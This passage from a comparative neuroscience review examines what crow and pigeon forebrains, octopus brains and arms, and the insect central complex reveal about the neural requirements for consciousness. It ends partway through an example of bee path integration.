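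The mesopallium was the main exception. Its excitatory neurons resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex and in the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells just beneath the cortex. In the 2024 preprint, Zaremba and colleagues called the match with the deep layers a homology, meaning that birds and mammals inherited these cells from a common ancestor. In the version published in *Science*, they more cautiously described the gene activity as "akin".

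The caution seems justified. Some of the matching mouse neurons send signals to the thalamus, whereas most mesopallial neurons connect to other parts of the forebrain. There is no obvious reason why cells with different functions would independently evolve to use the same genes, so the match is some evidence that they were inherited from a common ancestor. But the two groups of cells come from different parts of the embryo, which is evidence against it. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found a similar exception when they compared early-born chick and mouse neurons. The two findings are not fully independent, because the papers share two authors.

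*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help determine which genes a cell switches on. The team trained deep-learning models to recognise each cell type's enhancer patterns, then measured how similar the patterns were across species. Inhibitory neurons and the brain's non-neuronal cells again matched closely. Two lineages are unlikely to arrive at such similar patterns for so many cell types by chance, so this is strong evidence that birds and mammals inherited these cells from a common ancestor.

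In chick embryos, the neurons of the hyperpallium and the nidopallium are clearly different, as expected from their separate origins, but by adulthood many have become almost indistinguishable. Zaremba and colleagues found thousands of stretches of DNA that were more accessible in some cell types than in others, but no significant differences between cells of the same type from the two regions. Neurons with different origins can therefore end up with the same gene activity in a single brain, presumably because they do similar work. The same could happen between a bird and a mammal, so similar gene activity in adults does not prove common descent.

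Researchers have not agreed on how far the bird forebrain differs from mammalian cortex. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* emphasises how many cell populations vertebrates share despite the different layouts of their forebrains. I would not yet put much confidence in either answer to whether the sensory circuits as a whole were inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately. The inhibitory neurons look inherited, but the excitatory neurons of the nidopallium seem to have evolved separately, which matters more here because the NCL is part of the nidopallium. Nieder notes that some researchers have tied consciousness to specific types of cortical neuron, and the crow results count against that idea if the crow's NCL lacks those types. The evidence that it lacks them is indirect, because the gene studies used chickens and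 did not examine the NCL separately.

### Neuron numbers

Bird brains are small, but Nieder points out that the ridge contains as many neurons as primates with much larger brains have, so its neurons must be packed much more densely. We can therefore learn little from the crow's small forebrain about whether a brain with far fewer neurons could be conscious.

### Hubs in the pigeon forebrain

The bird forebrain most resembles mammalian cortex at the largest scale. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) contains the first wiring diagram of a bird's forebrain. The team divided one hemisphere of the pigeon forebrain into 52 areas and looked for connections between them in four decades of tracing studies, 34 in all according to Imperial College London's *Birds and humans have similar brain wiring*.

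The researchers entered the results in a table with 52 rows and 52 columns. A cell contained a 1 if a study had shown a connection from the row's area to the column's area, and a 0 if nobody had reported one. They found 344 connections, about 13% of the 2,652 possible. The table does not record how strong a connection is or what it does. A 0 may mean only that nobody has found the connection yet, so heavily studied areas, such as the NCL, may look slightly better connected than they are.

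Even so, the network had five modules, groups of areas with more connections to one another than to the rest. A signal could get from one area to another in an average of 2.4 steps. Networks that combine tight local groups with short routes are called "small-world" networks. On a standard index of this property, the pigeon network scored 1.40, between cat cortex at 1.30 and macaque cortex at 1.71.

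A hub is an area through which an unusually large share of the shortest routes pass. To find the hubs, the team calculated a score called betweenness centrality:

BC(h) = sum over all pairs (i, j) of g_ij(h) / g_ij

Here g_ij is the number of shortest routes between areas i and j, and g_ij(h) is the number of those that pass through area h. If there are two equally short routes from a visual area to a motor area and one goes through the NCL, the NCL gets half a point for that pair. It gets a full point if both do, and nothing if neither does. An area's score is the sum of its points over every pair.

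The five areas with the highest scores were also the only ones in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections. One was the NCL, and two were parts of the arcopallium that help prepare movements. The fourth belongs to the hippocampal region, and the fifth, at the upper edge of the pallium, has connections like those of the mammalian cingulate cortex. These areas closely resemble the hubs of mammalian brains, which include prefrontal, premotor, cingulate and hippocampal areas.

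Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that this network could be a global workspace, with the modules as its specialised processors and the hubs as its core. They describe the five hubs as densely interconnected, but the original analysis supports this for only three, the NCL and the two parts of the arcopallium. In the table of connections, the hippocampal hub is directly linked to only one of those three, and the fifth hub to none. The pigeon may well have a workspace, but on this evidence its core is smaller than the full set of five hubs and lies mainly in the areas that link thought to action.

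The hubs also differ in their likely history. Shanahan and colleagues think birds and mammals probably inherited the hippocampal hub, whereas the NCL and the arcopallial hubs probably became hubs separately. Zacks and colleagues, whose work Maldarelli and Güntürkün discuss, have proposed that the hippocampal region was the workspace of early vertebrates and that other areas later took over the role in both birds and mammals. If so, both lineages inherited a workspace that later moved to different tissue, which would be a good example of one function surviving a change of structure. The proposal is based on comparing anatomy, and nobody has tested it directly.

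A wiring diagram shows which connections exist but not when the brain uses them. In *Mapping functional connectivity*, Chenard (2026) used optical imaging to find areas of the pigeon brain whose activity rises and falls together, with results comparable to those from fMRI. Using this kind of method during a task like the crows' could show whether activity spreads more widely when a bird reports a stimulus than when it misses one.

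### How well birds fit the three theories

Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that birds mostly meet the requirements of global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory, but that nobody has shown they meet those of integrated information theory.

The anatomical case for a global workspace in birds is fairly good, for the reasons above. The case from brain activity is weaker, because researchers have not recorded a broadcast across several areas. The crow neurons that signal "not seen" also complicate it, because the theory normally describes ignition as triggered by a stimulus, and their activity followed the absence of one. Maldarelli and Güntürkün think this might extend the theory or challenge it.

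Birds clearly have the two-way connections that recurrent processing theory requires, both in the visual areas and in the NCL. The theory also requires that birds use these connections during perception, and the paper is not quite consistent about whether they do. According to one passage, they seem to, because studies of other tasks found that feedback changes the activity of groups of neurons. According to the summary, this remains unproven without an experiment. The summary's view seems better, since feedback that affects neurons during some task is not necessarily what makes a bird see.

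Integrated information theory is the hardest to apply to birds. Its supporters look for a grid-like structure, and the main anatomical evidence for one is a honeycomb pattern of tiny columns in layer 5 of the mouse cortex. Nobody has found such a pattern in birds. The layers and columns of the sensory pallium might contain one, but the NCL seems less likely to. Maldarelli and Güntürkün note that no one has shown that the pattern causes consciousness even in mammals, so its absence in birds would not prove much.

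They propose a more direct test, the magnetic-pulse method, which produces a score called the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Electrodes record how the brain's response to the pulse spreads. Software converts the recording into a grid of ones and zeros that shows where and when the brain responded, then compresses the grid by finding repeated patterns. The sequence 010101010101 is easy to compress because "01, six times" describes it completely. An irregular sequence of the same length needs a longer description. The harder the grid is to compress, the higher the index.

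The score is low if the response dies out close to the pulse, because most of the grid is then zeros, or if the whole brain responds in unison, because every row then looks alike. A high score requires a response that reaches many areas and takes a different form in each, which is roughly what "integrated information" means in the theory.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest measuring the index in birds when they are awake, in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as researchers have done in rodents. A clear fall in the index from waking to anaesthesia would suggest that a bird's waking brain integrates information in much the same way as a mammal's, despite its different layout. This result would not show whether a crow saw a particular grey square, because the index compares overall states, not individual experiences. The index is also only a substitute for Φ, and the threshold for a high score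 in humans might not suit a brain as small and dense as a crow's.

### Which requirements birds rule out

If the activity in the crow's NCL reflects experience, then the part of the brain that tracks a percept does not have to be a six-layered sheet. It probably also does not have to develop from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex or contain the same excitatory neurons. This would rule out the strictest versions of the view that consciousness requires a cortex.

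Birds do not rule out several other possible requirements for consciousness, because they meet them too. They have the same deep vertebrate brain structures as mammals, including the brainstem and thalamus, so they are not evidence against the view that consciousness is based there. They also have closely matching inhibitory neurons, layer-like circuits in their sensory areas, and very large numbers of cells. Their long-range wiring follows a similar pattern, with local modules, a few hubs and signals running in both directions. Any of these features might be essential to consciousness or just happen to be shared, and comparing birds with mammals cannot show which, because both have them.

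## The octopus: a large brain with no vertebrate plan

Birds inherited so much of the vertebrate brain that studying them cannot show which of those parts consciousness could do without. Octopuses inherited almost none of it, and their brains have no pallium, thalamus or vertebrate brainstem. This is why the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the octopus to argue for multiple realizability. If octopuses are conscious, that would be evidence against most of the anatomical requirements that the bird evidence cannot rule out. But nobody has found octopus neurons like the crow neurons whose activity matched the bird's report, so the case for octopus consciousness rests largely on how the animals learn and respond to injury.

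### Where the neurons are

According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022), an octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of vertebrates such as dogs. Most of them are outside the brain. The ranges below combine those figures with the counts in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, a review of the evidence by Schnell, Browning and colleagues.

| Part | Neurons | Main work |
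|---|---|---|
| Eight arms | 300 to 350 million | Touch, taste and the details of arm movement |
| Two optic lobes | 120 to 180 million | Vision |
| Central brain | 40 to 50 million | Choosing actions, learning, combining information |

Each arm has about 40 million neurons, nearly as many as the central brain. A nerve cord runs down the arm and collects signals from the suckers, each of which has a small cluster of neurons. At the base of the arms, a ring of fibres connects the eight cords to one another and to the brain.

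Relatively few nerve fibres connect the octopus's brain, optic lobes and arms. Carls-Diamante cites an estimate of about 30,000. Schnell and colleagues give a higher figure for sensory signals alone, with around 140,000 neurons carrying information from the arms to the brain, some of them indirectly. That is still only about one for every 2,000 neurons in the arms. By comparison, a single tract within the brain has 1.8 million fibres. Much of what the suckers detect reaches the brain only in reduced form, because clusters of neurons in the arm process it first.

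Movement works similarly. When an octopus reaches for a crab, the brain selects the action, and circuits in the arm contain the instructions for carrying it out. Researchers who electrically stimulated the brain's highest motor centres could make an octopus walk, swim or change colour, but not move one particular arm. Stimulating different spots could also produce the same movement. The researchers concluded that these centres have no point-by-point map of the body like the one in the mammalian cortex.

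### How the vertical lobe stores an association

The vertical lobe, at the top of the brain, contains about 25 million neurons, roughly half of those in the central brain. Octopuses that have lost it do badly at long-term learning, such as remembering which of two shapes comes with food, but keep their other survival behaviours.

To find out how the lobe works, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, mapped the connections in a small block of it, about a quarter of a millimetre by 0.4 millimetres and much thinner than that. They cut the block into 892 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced 516 pieces of nerve cell from slice to slice. Their results suggest the following account of how an octopus might learn that a white ball gives it an electric shock:

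1. The sight of the ball activates some of the 1.8 million fibres that enter the lobe from its neighbour, the superior frontal lobe.
2. Each fibre contacts only about 12 of the lobe's 22 million "simple" cells, and each simple cell receives input from only one fibre. The ball therefore activates its own sparse set of cells.
3. Strong activity strengthens the contacts between the fibres and these cells. The change can last because it triggers production of nitric oxide, which in turn reactivates the enzyme that makes it. Other fibres probably bring in the signal that something good or bad has happened.
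4. The simple cells converge on a much smaller number of output neurons, at a ratio of about 400 to 1. When the ball appears again, the strengthened contacts change the lobe's output, and the octopus keeps away.

The team also found a rarer type of cell, numbering about 400,000, that receives dozens to hundreds of inputs. These "complex" cells probably inhibit the output neurons when overall activity is high, which would keep the response specific to the ball.

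Signals in this circuit run almost entirely in one direction. Bidel and colleagues found fewer loops than chance would produce, and the few they found were all between fibres that enter from outside the lobe. This is a problem for the view that the vertical lobe is the octopus's cortex. According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires signals to return to earlier stages, and according to integrated information theory, it requires parts that affect one another. The lobe's fast connections provide little of either. Loops might still run through other lobes, and chemicals that spread between cells could carry feedback that would not appear on a map of contacts between cells.

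Comparisons with vertebrate brains should therefore be treated as loose. The review *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022) likens the frontal and vertical lobes to the cortex because they combine inputs from all over the body and produce an elaborate response. Two lobes beneath them, the dorsal basal and subvertical lobes, would correspond to the thalamus because they relay those inputs upwards. But the mammalian cortex sends more connections back to the thalamus than it receives from it, and nobody has shown the same for the octopus. Other researchers compare the vertical lobe to the hippocampus, which seems to fit better with what happens when an octopus loses that lobe.

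The closest match to the octopus's vertical lobe may be in insects. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, point out that the vertical lobe, the insect mushroom bodies and the mammalian cerebellum all spread their inputs over many cells and then gather them onto a few. This arrangement is evidently good for learning but poor evidence of consciousness, because the cerebellum is the standard example of a large brain structure that contributes little to experience.

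*Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the vertical lobe resemble fly mushroom-body cells in the genes they use, and mentions a proposal that such structures have a common origin. If that is right, the octopus and insect learning centres did not evolve fully independently of each other, although both would still have evolved independently of anything in the vertebrate forebrain.

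### Crook's pain experiment

The best evidence that octopuses treat some of their own states as bad comes from an experiment the biologist Robyn Crook published in 2021. She adapted a test used on rats. It relies on the idea that an animal in lasting pain will come to dislike the place where it felt the pain and to like a place where the pain stopped.

Crook used Bock's pygmy octopus, whose body is about the size of a thumbnail. The tank had one chamber with spotted walls and another with stripes. On the first day, each octopus explored both for 15 minutes, and Crook noted which one it preferred. The next day she sedated it, injected one arm, let it recover and shut it in one chamber for 20 minutes. Later she repeated this with a second injection and the other chamber. The injections were dilute acetic acid, which irritates tissue, harmless salt water, or the local anaesthetic lidocaine.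 Five to six hours after the training, the octopus could again choose freely. There were four groups of seven or eight animals:

| Injection before the preferred chamber | Injection before the other chamber | Later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Acid | Salt water | Avoided the chamber it had preferred |
| Salt water | Salt water | No clear change |
| Acid | Lidocaine | Switched to the other chamber |
| Salt water | Lidocaine | No clear change |

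A reflex cannot easily explain the avoidance. The octopus was injected under sedation and entered the chamber only after the sedation wore off, so it had to connect the chamber with a state that continued well after the injection. Because of that connection, it avoided the chamber hours later, without another injection.

Every octopus injected with acid also groomed the injection site with its beak for the whole 20 minutes and removed a small patch of skin. Octopuses in earlier studies had groomed crushed or cut arms without stripping the skin, so the response seems to depend on the kind of injury as well as its location. Crook suggests that stripping the skin might help to release venom after a sting. Lidocaine stopped the grooming. In separate recordings, acid produced more than 30 minutes of activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain, which lidocaine quickly silenced.

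The evidence that octopuses value relief is weaker than the evidence that they avoid the acid. Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked a control group that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, and then spent 20 minutes in the other chamber while still injured. In a tank with two chambers, an animal that avoids one will spend more time in the other. The octopuses given lidocaine may have switched because the anaesthetic brought relief, or only because they were avoiding the chamber linked with acid.

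Even with that control, the experiment would be more direct evidence of valuation than of feeling. A robot could lower the score of any room where its damage sensor had been active, and then avoid it. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, apply this kind of check to animal evidence in general. If an artificial system could perform a function and there is no independent evidence that the system has experiences, they count the function as evidence of information processing but not as sufficient evidence of feeling. The octopus result still raises the probability of pain, because the same pattern accompanies pain in mammals and the octopus showed several parts of it together.

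*Designing Brains for Pain* offers a more specific objection, based on older experiments in which researchers removed parts of the octopus brain. An octopus without its inferior frontal system, which handles learning by touch, can still learn from shocks to avoid something it sees, and still swims away from harmful stimuli. Learning by sight depends on the vertical and superior frontal lobes. The paper concludes that pain would have to arise separately in several regions of one brain, and considers this unlikely.

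But the experiments show only that the octopus stores different lessons in different places. A shock could produce pain in some other region, which sends a signal to both learning systems. A person with a damaged hippocampus may forget where they burned a hand, but nobody concludes that the burn did not hurt. The objection still identifies a gap in the evidence, since no one has found the region where an octopus's pain would arise.

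### The eight criteria behind the UK law

Crook's experiment was one of more than 300 studies that the British government's advisers considered when deciding whether to protect octopuses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch led the review at the London School of Economics. The review was about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain or pleasure. Sentience is close to what this report means by consciousness, but the term emphasises states that feel good or bad.

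Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, used eight criteria. For each one, they graded their confidence that the animal met it. The same five researchers later updated the grades in the review by Schnell and colleagues. The results for octopuses were:

| Criterion | Birch and colleagues | Schnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
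| Receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | Very high |
| Brain regions that combine different senses | Very high | Very high |
| Pathways from the receptors to those regions | High | High |
| Drugs such as anaesthetics change the response to injury | High | High |
| Weighs a threat against a reward | Medium | Medium |
| Protects the particular place that is injured | Very high | Very high |
| Learns in ways that go beyond simple conditioning | Very high | Very high |
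| Values a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | High | Medium |

Evidence of sentience counted as "very strong" when confidence was high or very high for at least seven criteria, "strong" for five or six, and "substantial" for three or four. Octopuses met seven in 2021 but meet six in the published version of the update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), so the evidence is now "strong". The count fell because of the missing control in Crook's experiment.

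Birch's team recommended that British animal welfare law cover all cephalopods, along with decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. The government accepted this on 19 November 2021 and extended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to both groups (LSE, *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings*, 2021).

The grades measure how good the evidence is for each criterion, not how probable sentience is. A low grade usually means that few people have looked for evidence. The criteria also overlap. In a foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton asked whether animals that meet one of the two criteria involving drugs might tend to meet the other, in which case meeting both would be weaker evidence than meeting two unrelated criteria.

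The second step of the argument, that conscious animals share integration, selection and valuation, has a further problem. The review counts both brain regions that combine different senses and the weighing of threats against rewards as evidence of sentience. An octopus therefore scores well partly because it integrates and values, so citing its score to show that conscious animals have these functions is circular. The circularity is not a reason to reject the criteria for deciding which animals the law should protect, which is what Birch's team designed them for.

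The behavioural evidence on octopuses is weakest on whether they weigh costs against benefits, which matters for valuation. After being stung several times, octopuses stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, and they hesitate longer over a crab beside an unfamiliar object. Both observations suggest such weighing, but Schnell and colleagues found no study with the controls needed to show it. A proper test would vary both the cost and the benefit, for example by checking whether an octopus accepts a stronger sting for a better meal. Octopuses clearly treat some outcomes as bad, but nobody has yet shown that they compare good and bad outcomes on a common scale.

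### Vision and the arms

Few fibres connect the octopus's brain to its arms, but a maze experiment by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues, cited by Schnell and colleagues, shows that the animal can integrate at least some information from its eyes and arms. Common octopuses learned to guide a single arm through a transparent maze to a compartment with a visual marker. Because they saw the marker with their eyes and felt the maze walls with the arm, they had to combine information from both, and the brain had to influence one arm in particular. The stimulation experiments had suggested that the brain could not influence a single arm, but electrodes only crudely reproduce its own signals.

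In 2025, Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda tested integration differently, with an octopus version of the rubber-hand illusion. In the human version, a volunteer watches someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hidden hand receives the same strokes. Most people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Octopuses fall for the rubber hand illusion just like humans*, the researchers made a fake octopus arm from soft gel and attached it to an opaque partition. They touched the real and fake arms at matching places at the same moment, then pinched the fake one with tweezers.

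Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*, report that the octopus pulled back its real arm in 79% of these trials. It changed posture in 56%, changed colour in 47% and fled in 25%. There were three control conditions: the researchers touched the two arms at different times, they did not touch them at all, or the real arm was curved while the fake one was straight. In each of these conditions, the octopus pulled back its arm in at most 10% of trials, and the other responses almost disappeared.

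The tweezers never touched the real arm, so its own circuits had nothing to react to, and the command to pull it back must have depended on vision. The controls also show that the response depends on the timing of touch and the position of the arm. The brain therefore seems to receive more information about an arm's posture than we would expect without a body map, perhaps in a form that stimulation cannot reveal.

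It is less clear whether the octopus feels that the arm belongs to it. Cadete and Longo note that octopuses, unlike people, cannot describe the illusion, and that defensive responses may be much older than consciousness. A brain could combine sight, touch and posture to decide what needs defending without producing any sense of ownership. They still regard the result as some evidence of awareness, because the octopus responded to a precise combination of cues and in several different ways at once. The result is better evidence that the octopus integrates information from different senses, and it is about as direct as behavioural evidence of this can be.

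### One subject or several

If the octopus is conscious, the layout of its nervous system raises the possibility that it has more than one field of experience. Carls-Diamante's earlier work argued that octopus consciousness may not be unified. According to *Cephalopod Behavior*, this argument assumes that the structure of an animal's consciousness reflects the structure of its nervous system, so that a nervous system with loosely connected parts would produce loosely connected experience.

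The 2022 paper leaves the question of unity open and asks something slightly different, which is whether an arm might have experiences of its own in addition to any that arise in the brain. Carls-Diamante gives several reasons to take this seriously:

- A severed arm keeps working. Its suckers grasp whatever they touch for up to three hours, and when pricked, it pulls away and turns its suckers towards the needle.
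- The arm combines touch, taste and information about its own position, and may form a map of itself that the brain lacks.
- It may store information about recent contacts for minutes, or possibly up to an hour.

Stine, a student at the University of Illinois, reports that octopus arms kept learned preferences for certain objects after she chemically blocked their connection to the brain. If other laboratories confirmed this, it would be much better evidence of memory in the arm than reflexes are, but a student project is weak evidence on its own.

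The psychologist Jennifer Mather argues that octopus experience is unified, and Carls-Diamante acknowledges that evidence for this is accumulating. For example, an octopus that has learned a task with one eye can later perform it with the other, though less accurately. Each eye sends its signals to the optic lobe on its own side, so the two sides of the brain must share what they learn. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* also treats pain as requiring central monitoring and evaluation in addition to signals from damaged tissue. On that view, an arm alone could detect damage but not feel pain.

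The experiments fit Mather's position better than they fit the idea of nine separate minds. In Crook's study, acid in one arm changed where the whole animal chose to go several hours later. In the maze, vision guided an arm, and in the rubber-arm study, something the octopus saw made it withdraw a limb, change colour and sometimes flee. Information from the eyes and arms comes together to control the whole animal. Some coordination might not need the brain, however. In another study, octopuses wrapped uninjured arms around a crushed one, and the ring of fibres between the arms might be enough for that.

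None of this rules out an additional, simpler experience in the arm, because an arm could have one and still be under the brain's control, but there is little positive evidence for it. The human spinal cord pulls a hand away from a hot plate before the brain responds, and few people think the spinal cord feels the heat. An octopus arm does far more than a spinal reflex, and its 40 million neurons make it a more serious candidate for experience. Even so, an arm by itself would do poorly on the eight criteria. It has receptors for harmful stimuli and some ability to combine the senses, but nobody has shown that an isolated arm weighs a threat against a reward or values an anaesthetic.

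Either answer would change what integration could mean as a requirement for consciousness. If Mather is right, a single experience does not need dense connections across the whole nervous system. A narrow link that carries summaries would be enough to make an arm's injury part of that experience, and some 300 million neurons could do complicated work outside it. If an arm has its own experience, integration within that arm must be sufficient for consciousness, and the integrated information need not be available to the whole animal.

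The question may also have no sharp answer. *Cephalopod Behavior* reports the view that a single unified field is too simple a model for nervous systems as different as the octopus's. On this view, integration could be a matter of degree, with some information shared widely and some hardly at all. Researchers who treat integration as a requirement for consciousness would then have to specify how much is needed and between which parts. The behavioural experiments show that the octopus has some integration, but they don't establish how much is required.

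### Recordings from the octopus brain

Brain recordings might eventually help with these questions, but researchers have only recently managed to record from octopuses that are free to move. An octopus has no skull to hold the equipment, and its arms can reach any part of its body and pull the electrodes out. In 2023, Gutnick and colleagues solved both problems by placing a small recorder inside the body, out of reach. They recorded for up to 12 hours from three animals while filming them. Some of the brain activity resembled patterns in mammals, and some consisted of large, slow waves that nobody had described before. The researchers could not match any of these patterns to a particular behaviour.

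Studies of sleep have given clearer results. In 2023, Aditi Pophale and colleagues reported that octopuses have two kinds of sleep. They spend most of their sleep lying still and pale, but about once an hour, for roughly a minute, their eyes and arms twitch and their skin runs through patterns they also show when awake. Activity in the central brain during these episodes resembles waking activity. People often have vivid dreams in a similar stage of sleep, so some have speculated that octopuses dream. The finding shows that the octopus brain changes between distinct overall states, as mammalian and bird brains do, but it provides no evidence about what the octopus experiences in any of them.

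The most important missing evidence is still a brain signal that changes with what an octopus reports seeing while the stimulus stays the same. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish what an octopus consciously sees from what its nervous system merely responds to. In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch recommend using methods from research on human vision to make this distinction in animals, and call for similar methods to separate conscious from unconscious feelings such as pain.

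Training octopuses for a version of the crow experiment looks possible, since they can learn to tell shapes apart and to change their response according to a cue. Choosing where to record would be harder. The crow researchers had good reason to place their electrodes in the NCL, which does similar work to the prefrontal cortex. The octopus brain has about 30 lobes, and nobody yet knows which of them, if any, would show activity that follows the octopus's report.

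## The insect central complex and the comparison with the vertebrate midbrain

Researchers know much more about what the parts of an insect brain do than about the lobes of an octopus brain. Andrew Barron, a biologist at Macquarie University in Sydney, and Colin Klein, a philosopher then at the same university, used this knowledge to argue that insects are conscious. Most arguments about invertebrate consciousness start from behaviour. In 2016 Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, started from the work that the brain does, and later that year they expanded the argument in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*. It runs as follows:

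1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and the structures around it build a unified model of the moving animal in its surroundings, weighted by what the animal needs.
2. Building such a model is enough for basic experience.
3. The insect brain builds a model of the same kind.
4. Insects therefore have basic experience.

Insects have neither a cortex nor a midbrain, so if the argument is sound, consciousness requires neither structure, only the functions that the midbrain performs in vertebrates.

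The conclusion is about whether insects can experience anything at all, not what they experience. Klein drew this distinction in Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness and Ego?*, saying that the midbrain makes us able to be aware, while the cortex determines much of what we are aware of.

### What the midbrain does

The first two premises come from Merker, who argued that a brain has to settle its target, action and motives together. In vertebrates, several structures share this work. The superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain, receives maps of what the animal sees, hears and feels on its skin, along with signals about balance and eye position. The hypothalamus tracks needs such as hunger and thirst. In the basal ganglia and nearby regions, possible actions compete for control of the muscles.

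The colliculus also helps with a problem that every moving animal faces. When a cat turns its head to the left, the image of a motionless room slides to the right across its field of view. Unless the brain corrects for this, the cat cannot tell a running mouse from the effect of its own movement. Correcting once, in a model that combines the senses, can be more efficient than correcting each sense separately. It is also more accurate, because each sense carries different information about how the body is moving.

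Merker describes the outcome as a decision-making centre nested inside a map of the body, which is nested inside a map of the world. All three use coordinates centred on the animal. He thinks this arrangement produces the first-person perspective of facing a world from inside a body.

The first premise holds up fairly well as a description of what these structures do. Lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split from ours very early, have all the main parts. But "midbrain" is a loose label, since the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia lie outside it, and Key and colleagues object to the unusual terminology. It is also partly a matter of interpretation whether these parts build one unified model or are several cooperating systems.

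### Mammals and children without a cortex

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from brains that have lost their cortex. Merker cites mammals that still pursued goals after experimenters removed their cortex. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* adds that such animals can learn in rudimentary ways, and that a casual observer might sometimes mistake them for intact ones.

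Merker relied partly on rats that Woods had operated on in 1964. According to Key and colleagues, Merker later reported that the midbrain was the highest part of the brain these rats had left. If so, the rats would also have lacked the basal ganglia, which makes them evidence about fewer structures than Barron and Klein have in mind. Goltz's old objection that an experimenter sees only movements also applies to this evidence.

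The children with hydranencephaly whom Merker met at Disney World were between ten months and five years old, and he filmed them for four hours. He also read more than 26,000 emails from an internet group of parents and carers and saved about 1,200 that described revealing incidents, according to his account quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier assessed four children with the condition, in good conditions, and judged all four conscious by the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination. Those children preferred certain music and distinguished familiar people from strangers, as Sal-Sarria and colleagues recount. Some of the children in Merker's account learned to switch on a toy, according to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*.

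A child who throws a switch to start a toy has learned what the switch does, which a simple reflex cannot explain. It is harder to rule out that the child learned this without awareness, or that parents' hopes influenced what the emails reported. Key and colleagues object that Merker recorded impressions of five children without analysing their brain scans or testing their senses quantitatively.

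Scans would matter because these children usually have some cortex. Merker himself listed the remnants that can survive: parts of the visual cortex, the underside of the temporal lobes, and tissue along the midline that extends into the frontal lobe. A scan reproduced in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* shows one of these frontal remnants in a child described as having no cortex. Merker did not compare each child's scan with what the child could do. If the children with the least cortex were as responsive as the others, the remnants would be a poor explanation for their responsiveness. The brainstem contains structures that can preserve hearing without a cortex, so a child's response to music may not depend on a remnant, but this does not show that the child experiences the music.

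A viral infection destroyed the insula on both sides of one adult patient's brain. Some researchers consider this region of cortex essential for feeling. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reproduces an interview in which the patient calmly confirms having a sense of self. This counts against the view that the insula is essential, but the patient still had the rest of the cortex.

Klein and Barron also cite a 2012 study in which Långsjö and colleagues scanned people who were waking from anaesthesia. Deep structures became active first, with what the researchers called "only minimal cortical activity". The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson objected that minimal activity is still activity. Klein and Barron reply in *Insect consciousness* (2016), which responds to 19 commentaries, that the active cortical area, the anterior cingulate, receives strong input from the deep structures. They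 add that patients who lose it on both sides stop speaking and moving, but are probably still conscious.

Key and colleagues object more directly that removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on the vision of rodents and primates, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Klein and Barron answer that losing one kind of content, even all of vision, is not the same as losing the capacity for experience. They also note that the two regions inhibit each other in complicated ways, citing James Sprague, who in 1966 removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains. The cats ignored everything in the opposite half of their visual field, but began responding again after Sprague also damaged the colliculus on the side opposite the removed cortex. Some of the apparent blindness had come from suppression of the intact midbrain. However, blindsight shows that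 responding to a stimulus does not require consciously seeing it, so the cats may not have regained conscious vision.

### The debate in 2026

A growing number of researchers take the subcortical view seriously, according to Scientific American, but it has not convinced the field as a whole. Almost everyone agrees that consciousness in a healthy human depends on a continuous exchange between the cortex and the structures below it, but they disagree about whether the lower structures alone could sustain any experience.

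*Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, November 2026) describes an argument from two neuroscientists based on brain stimulation. Electrical stimulation of the cortex can make patients see flashes or hear noises, but they rarely report pain. The two neuroscientists take this as a sign that raw feeling arises in the brainstem. The observation fits their view, but pain might instead depend on a pattern of cortical activity that a crude electrical pulse rarely reproduces. Electrical stimulation of the octopus brain was misleading in a similar way.

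By late 2026, researchers had reasonable evidence that deep brain structures do more for consciousness than keep a person awake, but they had not shown that a person can feel anything without a cortex.

### How the central complex steers

The third premise depends largely on the central complex. In fruit flies, part of this structure is a ring of cells that works like a compass. In a 2015 study that Klein and Barron cite, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded the activity of these cells while a fly walked on a ball. One patch of the ring was active at any moment, and it moved round the ring as the fly turned. The patch still tracked the fly's turns in the dark, though less accurately.

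The central complex keeps this heading up to date using landmarks, the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and sensors that register touch and the position of the limbs. When the insect turns itself, it can also use a copy of the command to its muscles. If a fly turns 20 degrees to the left, its brain can predict that the scene will slide 20 degrees to the right and cancel that much of the visual signal. If the scene slides 25 degrees, the other 5 must come from something else, such as a gust of wind.

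To steer, an insect needs a goal as well as a heading. Suppose a bee flies 40 metres east from its hive, then 30 metres north to a flower.

1. On the way out, its brain adds up direction and distance. The total is 40 metres east and 30 metres north.
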